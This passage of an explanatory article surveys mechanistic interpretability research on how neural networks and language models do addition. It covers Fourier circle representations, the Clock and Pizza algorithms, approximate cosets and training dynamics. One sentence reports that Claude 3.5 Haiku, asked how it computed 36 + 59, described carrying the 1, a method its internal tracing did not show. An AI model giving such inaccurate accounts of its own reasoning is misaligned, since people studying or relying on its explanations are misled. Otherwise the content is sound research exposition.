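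None of these runs grokked. When the team changed the modulus to 997, which makes the task easier, grokking occurred again for tables with numbers up to 196, 396 and 596. Whether a range counts as wide also depends on the network. On addition modulo 97, comprehension was more common when the network's layers, attention heads and width were halved, and rare when they were doubled.

### Sums that a language model has already seen

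There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, close to the 9,409 in addition modulo 97. A language model trained on a large share of the internet has probably seen all 10,000. The answers take up about 76,000 bits, and the models have billions of weights, so they have plenty of room to store the table.

Many of these models receive small numbers as single symbols. A language model splits text into tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has a single token for every number up to 361. Pythia-6.9B has one for every number up to 557, and Llama 3.1 8B for every number up to 999. The models split longer numbers into several tokens.

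Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested these three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. GPT-J's internal state for each number fits a shape made of a line and four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. In effect, this is the circle procedure for a modulus of 100, at frequencies 50, 20, 10 and 1, with the line distinguishing sums that differ by 100, such as 95 and 195.

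To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the fitted state for the right one. The right answer's score recovered nearly as much as it did with the real state. A shape fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, so it remains unclear whether GPT-J adds them or looks up the answer.

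Kantamneni and Tegmark could hardly have reached their conclusion from the numbers 0 to 9 alone, because ten numbers go around the circle of period 10 only once, and a pattern has to repeat before anyone can call it periodic. The conclusion also might not hold above 99. The position of GPT-J's number states along their strongest direction changes linearly up to 99 and then jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models of other sizes, or with other ways of splitting numbers into tokens, to use other algorithms.

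A wider range produced a different description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) mainly studied Llama 3 8B, but also GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, with numbers and answers between 0 and 1,000. They found that most of the important neurons each follow a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, they could match 91 percent to a rule of this kind. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent.

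They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization, and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". The two findings are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 could be reading the circle of period 10, and a neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 could be reading the line. A rule about last digits works for numbers of any size, but a rule about answers from 150 to 180 doesn't help with an answer of 1,500, so the model would need more neurons for each new range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues add that they might have reached a different conclusion with a model that reads one digit per token.

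### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

A stored table and a calculation can work together, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the parts of the network that are active on 36 + 59 and found two pathways. One contains a feature (a pattern of internal activity with a recognizable meaning) that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and leads to "the sum ends in 5". The other combines rough sizes, a number near 36 and a number near 60, to reach "the sum is near 92".

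The estimate of 92 and the last digit 5 each leave many possible answers. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The model never has to carry a 1, because the estimate settles the tens digit. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum.

A hand-built version shows how much storage this saves. Suppose a network has a table of last digits, with 100 entries, and a table of rough sums, in which it first rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 5. Then 36 becomes 35, 59 becomes 60, and the rough sum is 95. Rounding moves each number by at most 2, so the rough sum is never more than 4 off, and the method is always exact. It needs this many entries:

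| Numbers up to | Possible sums | Last-digit entries | Rough-sum entries | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 109 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 100 | 441 | 541 |
| 999 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 40,401 | 40,501 |

For one-digit numbers the method is pointless, since it stores more than a plain list of the answers would. A researcher who tested a network only on the 100 one-digit sums would find about one entry for each and rightly call it a stored table. With numbers up to 99, the same last-digit table is one part of a procedure. The entry for 6 and 9 is used in 100 sums, or 200 if it covers both orders, as the feature in Haiku does.

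In the bottom row, the method looks more like a table again. From two digits to three, the number of sums grows 100-fold and the number of entries grows 75-fold, because the rough sums are stored in a table. A network that calculated the rough size, for instance by adding positions along a line, would avoid this growth. Haiku's rough pathway also contains a look-up feature, but Lindsey and colleagues mapped such features only on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which is too small a range to tell how the storage would grow.

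The team tested the last-digit feature well outside plain arithmetic. It is active in tables of costs, columns of astronomical measurements and academic citations. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so finding the volume's year means adding 36 to 1959, and the feature for 6 and 9 is active just before the year. When the team replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. It is hard to explain how one entry serves so many different problems if the model stores each answer separately.

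The tracing method works on a simplified stand-in for the network, and the team says it gives a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is why it matters that they made the swap in the real model. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they found no sign of this in their tracing.

### Longer numbers and longer sums

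A shortcut can be exact for small numbers and start to fail as they get longer. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models decide whether to carry by looking only one digit ahead. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to choose the first digit before it has worked out the rest. Looking one digit ahead is enough for 6 + 9, because each number has only one digit. For 47 + 56 = 103, the model would look only at the tens digits, which add up to 9, and begin its answer with 9 instead of 1. It would miss the carry from 7 + 6, which is one digit further on.

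When numbers with random digits are added, a column's carry depends on the columns to its right in 10 percent of cases for two numbers, 20 percent for three, and 30 percent for four. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for more.

In Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, the range grows by length. They trained language models on addition up to a certain number of digits and then gave them longer numbers:

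| Model | Longest numbers in training | Right, up to that length | Right, 1–2 digits longer | Right, 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, with a special number encoder | 6 digits | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

A model that adds correctly up to six digits could be following any rule that agrees with addition over that range, as in Kripke's "quus" example.

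The collapse is evidence that these models did not learn addition in general, but it doesn't show that they stored answers. There are a trillion pairs of numbers with up to six digits, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so Levesque's argument from size rules out a table. The model must calculate in some way that stops working on longer numbers. One reason may be that it has trouble lining up the digits. The column labels in the last row mark which digits line up and contain nothing about adding or carrying, yet they raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34 percent. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure to it.

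Some studies suggest that working digit by digit is common in larger models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate pathways for each digit position, even in Llama 3 models, which receive a number like 147 as a single token. On three-digit sums, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found the digits arranged in a circle in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Unlike a range of answers such as 150 to 180, a circle of ten digits can work for every column of a long number.

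### A small table that nobody needed to store

A wide range of inputs can rule out a stored table, but a narrow range doesn't show that a model uses one. For example, Llama 3.1 8B can answer which month comes six months after August. With twelve months and up to twelve steps, there are only 144 such questions, so the model could easily store all the answers. The task is addition modulo 12, as on a clock face. According to *a geometric calculator*, an analysis by the interpretability company Goodfire, the model instead turns August into 8, adds 8 + 6 = 14 using circles of the kind Kantamneni and Tegmark described, and turns 14 back into February.

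Testing only the 144 month questions would give no behavioural evidence that the network calculates the answers, and the table's small size would suggest that it had stored them. The evidence for calculation is that parts of the network used for these questions also add ordinary numbers. This kind of evidence isn't available for a network trained only on the addition table modulo 113, because it has no other task.

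## What in the weights distinguishes an algorithm from a stored table?

For a network trained only on the addition table, the evidence has to come from its weights. Nanda and colleagues traced the calculation through their one-layer transformer and found the circle procedure running at five frequencies. They checked this interpretation in several ways, some much better than others at ruling out a stored table.

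### How the transformer adds

The embedding gives each number 128 learned values, which rise and fall as sines and cosines from one number to the next. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are large in the embedding, and the later layers use five of them, called the network's key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The identities for adding angles contain products such as cos x · cos y, so the network has to multiply. The attention heads, which set how much the network copies from each of the two numbers, do some of this multiplication. In two of the four heads, both the proportion copied and the copied values follow a wave at one frequency (35 in one head, 52 in the other), so the head multiplies one wave by another. The other two heads mostly pass all five frequencies along. The 512 neurons supply the remaining products. Each neuron adds up its inputs and returns the total, or zero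 if the total is negative. This bend at zero has a similar effect to the squaring in the network of Morwani and colleagues, where (x + y)² contains the product 2xy.

After the neurons, the network holds the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b at each key frequency. The output weights multiply these by the cosine and sine of the angle for each candidate answer, which gives the circle procedure's score for that answer.

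Take 50 + 70, which is 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a turn, or 44.6 degrees. That puts 50 at 70.1 degrees, with coordinates (0.34, 0.94), and 70 at 242.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.47, −0.88). The identities give:

cosine of the sum = (0.34)(−0.47) − (0.94)(−0.88) ≈ 0.67

sine of the sum = (0.94)(−0.47) + (0.34)(−0.88) ≈ −0.74

These are the coordinates of 7, at 312.2 degrees. But eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to 356.8, almost a full turn, so the numbers eight above and eight below 7 (15 and 112) sit right beside it on this circle. The numbers 16 away (23 and 104) are the next closest. The other frequencies pull them apart:

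| Frequency | Right answer (7) | 8 away (15 and 112) | 16 away (23 and 104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

Frequency 35 rules out the answers 8 away from the right one but hardly affects those 16 away, which need frequency 52 to rule them out. If all five frequencies count equally, 23 and 104 score highest of the 112 wrong answers, 2.41 below the right answer.

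The procedure needs 1,130 coordinates for the input numbers and another 1,130 for the candidate answers, which together are less than a fifth of the number of cells in the table of answers. These coordinates are themselves a memorized table, because the network has no formula for a sine. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, call the embeddings of similar networks a "memorized lookup table". But each number's position is used in 225 sums, while an entry in a table of answers is used in only one.

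### Which measurements could a stored table fake?

The storage network makes a useful comparison, both in its plain form and in the form whose output weights copy the circle procedure's scores, here for the five key frequencies. This is what each measurement of Nanda and colleagues finds in their transformer, and what it would find in the two storage networks:

| Measurement | Transformer | Plain storage network | Storage network with copied scores |
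|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in the weights that read the numbers | 6 of 56 | All 56, equally | All 56, equally |
| Neurons that follow a single frequency | 433 of 512 | None | None |
| Independent patterns in the output weights | About 10 | 113 | 10 |
| Variation in the scores that five frequencies explain | 95% | 9% | 100% |
| Answers after deleting those frequencies from the scores | No better than guessing | All still right | No better than guessing |

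The two bottom rows contain the most quoted results. Nanda and colleagues fitted all 1.4 million output scores (113 candidates for each of 12,769 sums) with one weight for each of the five key frequencies, and these weights explained 95 percent of the variation. Replacing the network's scores with the fitted ones lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss sharply, but deleting any other frequency did no harm. Four more networks with different random starts had three or four key frequencies each, mostly different from one network to the next. Deleting all of a network's key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 a network would get by giving every answer the same score.

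These results rule out the plain storage network. Its pattern of one 1 and 112 zeros equals the sum of all 56 cosine waves in equal amounts, so any five of them account for only 9 percent of it. Without those five, the right answer still scores 0.91 and no wrong answer reaches 0.09. But output scores are behaviour, so no test on the scores alone can distinguish a storage network with copied scores from a network that adds.

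The output weights don't distinguish an algorithm from a stored table either. Nanda and colleagues found that ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce the weights from neurons to scores with an error under 0.55 percent. Keeping only those ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss, and deleting only those ten raised it to 5.27. The storage network with copied scores would pass this test too, because its output weights also combine only ten patterns.

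You can recognize a stored table by its neurons. In either storage network, a neuron for 5 + 4 responds only along row 5 and column 4. In the transformer, 433 of the 512 neurons respond in waves across the whole table, and a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85 percent of each of these neurons' variation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3 percent and accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the parts of the formulas that depend on a + b, the loss fell by 77 percent.

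The embedding is weaker evidence than the neurons. A network could place its numbers on a few circles and still store every sum separately in the neurons that follow.

### Clock or pizza

It is easier to show that a network doesn't store the table than to say exactly which algorithm it uses. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that it always weighted both numbers equally. Both kinds learned the table and put the numbers on circles, but they seemed to combine the positions differently. Zhong and colleagues call the method that adds angles the Clock and the other the Pizza.

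The Pizza uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. In addition modulo 7, four pairs add up to 2, ignoring order: 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5. On the circle with frequency 1, all four midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, at 51.4 degrees, which is half the angle of 2. Every answer has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values instead of products, and neurons that return zero for negative totals can easily compute absolute values.

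The method has a weak spot near the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is a full radius from the centre, for 4 + 5 it is 0.90, for 0 + 2 it is 0.62, and for 3 + 6 only 0.22, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other. The score shows the same weakness:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b) / p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It depends on the difference between the two numbers, which the Clock does not use. The second factor is the Clock's score.

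Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in each embedding. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent right. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles. With fewer circles, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. With one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula.

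*The Clock and the Pizza* also measures whether a small change in the first number's embedding affects the scores in the same way as a small change in the second's. It should in the Pizza, because only the midpoint of the two embeddings matters. The similarity was 99 percent in the Pizza network and 33 percent in the Clock network. As attention was changed gradually from fixed to ordinary, networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly definite point, which came later in wider networks. The paper suggests that networks in between may use some circles for the Pizza algorithm and others for the Clock.

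In the same paper, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that got every held-out sum right had embeddings that met a strict standard for being circular. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks for later work. High held-out accuracy suggests that the networks without circular embeddings also learned a rule, but the evidence above about circles does not apply to them directly, which makes their algorithm harder to name.

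### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first leaves the candidates 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second leaves 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

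A prime such as 113 has no useful cosets, because its only divisors are 1 and itself. But the circles provide something similar. At frequency 14, neighbours on the circle are 8 apart, so the numbers closest to 7 are 15 and 112, then 23 and 104. At frequency 35, neighbours are 42 apart. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours on one circle an approximate coset. A neuron that follows a wave and returns zero for negative totals responds only on part of the circle, so a nonzero output in effect narrows the answer to that run.

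The answer to 50 + 70 modulo 113 is 7. Eleven numbers lie within five places of 7 on the circle for frequency 14, and eleven do on the circle for frequency 35. Only 7, 23 and 104 are in both groups. On the circle for frequency 52, 23 and 104 are each 41 places from 7, which leaves 7 as the answer. McCracken and colleagues call this method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. On their account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of finding which groups contain the answer.

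They also prove that a network needs only a few frequencies, a number that grows with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, by their theorem, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than 0.4. They then trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs on widely varying moduli, and in all three the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. These networks pass the test of growth because the number of coordinates they store grows roughly as p times the logarithm of p, more slowly than the number of cells in the table.

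An exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, as the adding network of Morwani and colleagues does. Counting stored numbers doesn't distinguish such a network from a stored table, and its scores have the same shape as those of the plain storage network, so the only evidence that it adds is in its neurons.

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, from the same group, makes the stronger claim that a pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. It covers 703 trained networks of each of four designs, and two networks published by Zhong and colleagues. Before the neurons apply their nonlinearity, the activity in the supposed Clock network forms the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter summary by Moisescu-Pareja,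 McCracken and colleagues, reports that both designs contain both patterns, with midpoints in the first layer and angle sums later in the network.

The two designs aren't identical, however. When the group compared where neurons respond most strongly, the statistical distance between the designs was 0.03, while each was at least 0.17 from an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side. But the distance between the designs was 0.78 on the measure that Zhong and colleagues used, the similarity of responses to the two numbers. The group points out that this measure doesn't separate every pair of networks. It does separate the designs overall, so they combine the numbers differently in some way.

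Whether that makes one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers, which was also the difficulty with Pylyshyn's basic operations. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the algorithm from the circuit, meaning the neurons that carry it out. The study trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier computation, but one standard rule concentrated it in the equivalent of 154 of the layer's 256 neurons, and a modified version spread it over the equivalent of 254. The number of neurons involved is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm. In every account, positions on a few circles serve all the sums, so none of these disagreements is a reason to think the network stored a table.

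### Two readings of the same shuffles

The disagreement is sharper for the table that combines the 120 shuffles of five objects, which has 14,400 cells. Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs on it and concluded that the networks use matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each candidate c a score that is highest when c is the combined shuffle. Adding angles is a special case, because a rotation can be written as a 2 by 2 matrix.

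Their evidence resembles that from the work on addition. In their main network, the embeddings used 17 of a possible 120 independent directions. Sixteen of these correspond to a set of 4 by 4 matrices and one to the shuffle's sign, which records whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. The theory's predicted scores explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting the part of the neurons' activity that matches the product of the 4 by 4 matrices raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

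Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, and that these match cosets of the shuffles, such as all the shuffles that send slot 5 to slot 1. One kind of neuron checks whether the combined shuffle does this. The second shuffle moves the object in slot 5 to some middle slot, and the first shuffle may or may not take that middle slot to slot 1. (The notation applies the right-hand shuffle first.) The neuron uses two short lists:

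| Middle slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the second shuffle moves slot 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value if the first shuffle takes this slot to slot 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two values cancel exactly when the middle slots match. If the second shuffle moves the object to slot 2 and the first takes slot 2 to slot 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If the first takes slot 4 to slot 1 instead, the total is −4. The neuron returns zero for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect this mismatch. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing slots, a network can identify any of the 120 shuffles without matrix multiplication.

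The same data could support both readings because they are mathematically close. If a network adds up the 25 checks, a candidate's score is the number of objects it puts in the right slot. With the 4 by 4 matrices, the score is that number minus 1. The scores differ only by a constant, so they can't favour either reading. The embeddings can't either, because the two short lists above are combinations of entries in the 4 by 4 matrices. The difference shows up only in single neurons, where Stander and colleagues found the steps between a few fixed values that the coset reading predicts.

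That favours their description of the neurons, though the matrices may still correctly describe what the whole layer computes. Wu and colleagues proposed a unified account in 2024 and checked it with proofs. Stander and colleagues took the episode as a warning that even on a task this simple it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### Is the Fourier description only convenient?

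The same worry applies to addition. Any list of 113 numbers, even a random one, can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves at the 56 frequencies, just as any point on a map has coordinates whichever way the axes run. Stander and colleagues describe the Fourier transform as a change of axes "much like any other". We therefore learn nothing about a network from finding that its weights can be written in sines and cosines.

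*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* makes the problem precise. Waves in a + b can build every pattern over the table that depends only on that sum and averages to zero. So can 113 yes-or-no signals, one for each possible sum (such as "the sum is 2"), each with its average subtracted. A neuron that only signals a sum of 2 would therefore get a perfect score on a measure of how much activity lies in this "Fourier" space of patterns, although its activity is not a wave.

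A handful of frequencies won't capture most of the variation in every list. In a random list, any five of the 56 frequencies would hold about 9 percent of the variation on average. Some frequencies will be stronger than others by chance, so researchers need a rule for which ones to count. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) counts a frequency only if its strength is more than twice a baseline for data with no periodic pattern.

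Interventions are a better answer if they act inside the network and include a comparison. Nanda and colleagues' comparison was to delete the 51 frequencies that the network doesn't rely on, which did no harm. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trains networks on modular arithmetic written in several artificial languages and tests them by changing the neurons' activity instead of the output scores. One test keeps only the average activity and five chosen Fourier components, and the other deletes those five. The researchers don't expect such components in a second task, picking the larger of two numbers, because its answer depends on order and not on a sum that wraps around, so a Fourier description that fitted that task equally well would be suspect.

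A harder test is to make a network give a particular wrong answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, which computes sums with Fourier features in 28 neurons of one layer, by pushing the model's internal state toward the pattern for a chosen answer. The researchers had to multiply the push by ten, and they suspect that these features alone don't fully override the rest of the calculation. The Fourier features may be only part of how a network that large computes a sum.

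Deleting a frequency can't show that sines and cosines are the right way to describe its parts, because any two axes in the plane of the circle would give the same result, and so would a description in terms of runs of neighbours. But the Pizza formula also predicted the effects of damage, which a merely convenient description wouldn't do. It implied that a network with one circle left would fail on pairs of numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle, and those were the pairs it got wrong.

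## What do networks learn when they are trained on the whole table?

Nearly all the networks described so far were trained on part of the table and then tested on sums left out of training. A network trained on every cell has no new sums to answer, so a complete list of the answers would work as well as a rule. The groups that have trained networks this way and examined the weights still found waves in them.

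He and colleagues trained on all 529 cells of the addition table modulo 23, mainly because this makes training more stable and the finished network easier to interpret. Their network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each candidate answer. It adds the input weights of the two numbers, replaces a negative total with zero (a rule called ReLU), and multiplies the result by each of its output weights. Both numbers use the same input weights, so 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 are the same input, and the table has 276 distinct inputs.

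This network is large enough to store all the answers, which take up about 1,250 bits, because it has 23,552 weights. It also has enough neurons. Suppose the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on get the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that every pair has its own total. For example, 5 and 4 get the values 32 and 16, and no other pair adds up to 48. With suitable input weights, a ReLU neuron returns zero up to a chosen total and rises steadily after it. A network with one such neuron for each of the 276 totals can change the slope of its scores at every total, so it can match any list of answers, whether or not they follow a rule.

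Training produced nothing like this. In each neuron, the input weights settled into a cosine wave of a single frequency k, and the output weights settled into a wave of the same frequency:

input weight for number a = α · cos(2πka / 23 + φ)

output weight for answer c = β · cos(2πkc / 23 + ψ)

Here α and β are the strengths of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases, or how far each wave is shifted. The output phase ψ was always twice the input phase φ, which fits the task because the two input numbers each contribute a shift of φ and the answer has to match both. The 512 neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies, with nearly equal strengths and phases spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues report the same pattern for other primes, provided the network has enough neurons and trains properly.

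Each neuron in this network affects scores all over the table, and a frequency, a phase and two strengths describe its 46 weights almost perfectly. In the storage network, each pair of neurons affects the scores in only one cell.

### How noisy neurons add up to the right answer

A single neuron of this kind adds badly. To see why, He and colleagues analyse a network that squares each total instead of applying ReLU. For the sum a + b, a neuron's contribution to the score of candidate c is then proportional to

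cos²(ω(a − b) / 2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

where ω stands for 2πk / p. The first term in the brackets is the circle procedure's score. The other two are errors, and they depend on the neuron's phase. Neurons with the same frequency but different phases therefore agree on the first term and disagree on the errors, which cancel if the phases are spread evenly.

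Three neurons are enough to show this. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, these are the values in the brackets for neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0° | 1.56 | 0.97 | −0.35 | −1.40 | −1.40 | −0.35 | 0.97 |
| Phase 60° | −0.27 | −0.53 | −0.39 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Phase 120° | −1.96 | 1.43 | 3.74 | 3.23 | 0.29 | −2.87 | −3.87 |
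| Average | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

On its own, the neuron with phase 0 would give 0, the one with phase 60 would give 5, and only the one with phase 120 would give the correct sum. But the average is exactly the circle procedure's score for this sum. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel. It depends on the difference between the two numbers, like the weak spot of the Pizza method, and it leaves two false peaks when summed over all frequencies. For 5 + 4 modulo 23, the right answer 9 scores 10.5 (in arbitrary units), the answers 10 and 8 score 4.75, and every other answer scores −1. The false peaks come from the squaring, because a neuron computes (x + y)², which contains x² and y² as well as 2xy. The network would use x² to add 5 to itself, so 5 + 5 = 10 and 4 + 4 = 8 each get half the right answer's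 boost above −1. The right answer still scores highest, and its lead grows as the weights grow.

He and colleagues also tested why the network uses all the frequencies. They built networks by hand, each with 128 neurons of equal strength, and varied only the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Phases matter as much. A network with all the frequencies but phases from only a fifth of the circle had a loss of 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from scoring every answer equally.

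### Which frequency wins in each neuron

Before training, a neuron's weights are random, so they contain all 11 frequencies at various strengths. He and colleagues worked out how each frequency changes while the weights are still small. If α and β are its strengths in the input and output weights, and m = 2φ − ψ is how far its phases are from the doubled-phase rule, then

rate of change of α = 2p · α · β · cos m

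rate of change of β = p · α² · cos m

rate of change of m = −p · (4β − α² / β) · sin m

No other frequency appears in these equations, so each one grows or shrinks independently. A frequency whose phases nearly match grows quickly, and as it grows its phases line up faster. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights set each frequency's strength and mismatch, which determine its chances. They prove that when all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same strength, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably comes to dominate.

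A small lead is enough because growth speeds up with size. Suppose two frequencies have phases that already match and input strengths √2 times their output strengths, β. Each β then grows at a rate of 2pβ². If one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1, the second has reached only 5.5 when the first reaches 11. When the first reaches 110, the second has reached only 10, so a 10 percent lead has become an elevenfold one.

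The frequencies are independent because each update averages over the complete table, where the products of waves with different frequencies cancel. The equations hold only early in training, and the proofs assume very small starting weights and neurons that square their input. Still, their description of how the waves begin matches what the trained ReLU networks look like at the end.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, also trained on every pair, and their network learned the frequencies one at a time. The network has 18 squaring neurons and adds modulo 20. It receives each number as a fixed pattern of 20 values, shifted along by that number, and has to return the pattern shifted by the sum. The pattern mixes waves of three frequencies, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them from strongest to weakest. The loss stayed flat before each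 one, then dropped as a group of neurons grew large enough to carry that frequency.

According to Kunin and colleagues, the pull of a frequency on a small neuron grows with the cube of the frequency's strength in the input. Halving the strength makes the shortest possible wait before the network learns it eight times as long, other things being equal. Once the network has learned a frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the neurons that are still small start to learn the next strongest. A one-hot input contains every frequency at the same strength, so the starting weights determine the order instead. Kunin and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence about stored tables than that of He and colleagues, because its inputs are already made of waves.

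### Why a wave beats a list

These equations describe how waves form. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues shows that they are also the best solution, in a precise sense. It concerns the margin (the right answer's lead at equal total weight size) on the cell where that lead is smallest. The theorem has four conditions:

- p is a prime larger than 2, and the network trains on the whole table.
- The network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, which compute (u_a + v_b)² · w_c as in their hand-built networks.
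- It has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 88 for p = 23.
- The measure of size is a particular norm. Take the length of each neuron's list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), cube it, add up the cubes, and take the cube root.

The cube fits these neurons because doubling all of a neuron's weights makes its output eight times as large. A network can therefore split a neuron into several smaller copies that together give the same output, and the sum of the cubes stays the same.

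Under these conditions, the largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

In every network that reaches it, each neuron has a single frequency, the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. If both numbers use the same input weights, as in the network of He and colleagues, the two input phases are equal, so the output phase is twice the input phase, as they observed.

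The step that forces each neuron onto one frequency goes like this:

1. Instead of the smallest lead, take the average lead over the whole table, measured against the average wrong answer. This is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so it is enough to find the best single neuron.
2. Expand the square into u_a² · w_c, v_b² · w_c and 2 · u_a · v_b · w_c. The u_a² part doesn't help on average. For a fixed a, the right answer runs through every candidate as b runs through every number, so this part raises the right answer no more than the others. The same goes for the v_b² part, and only the part that contains both numbers is left.
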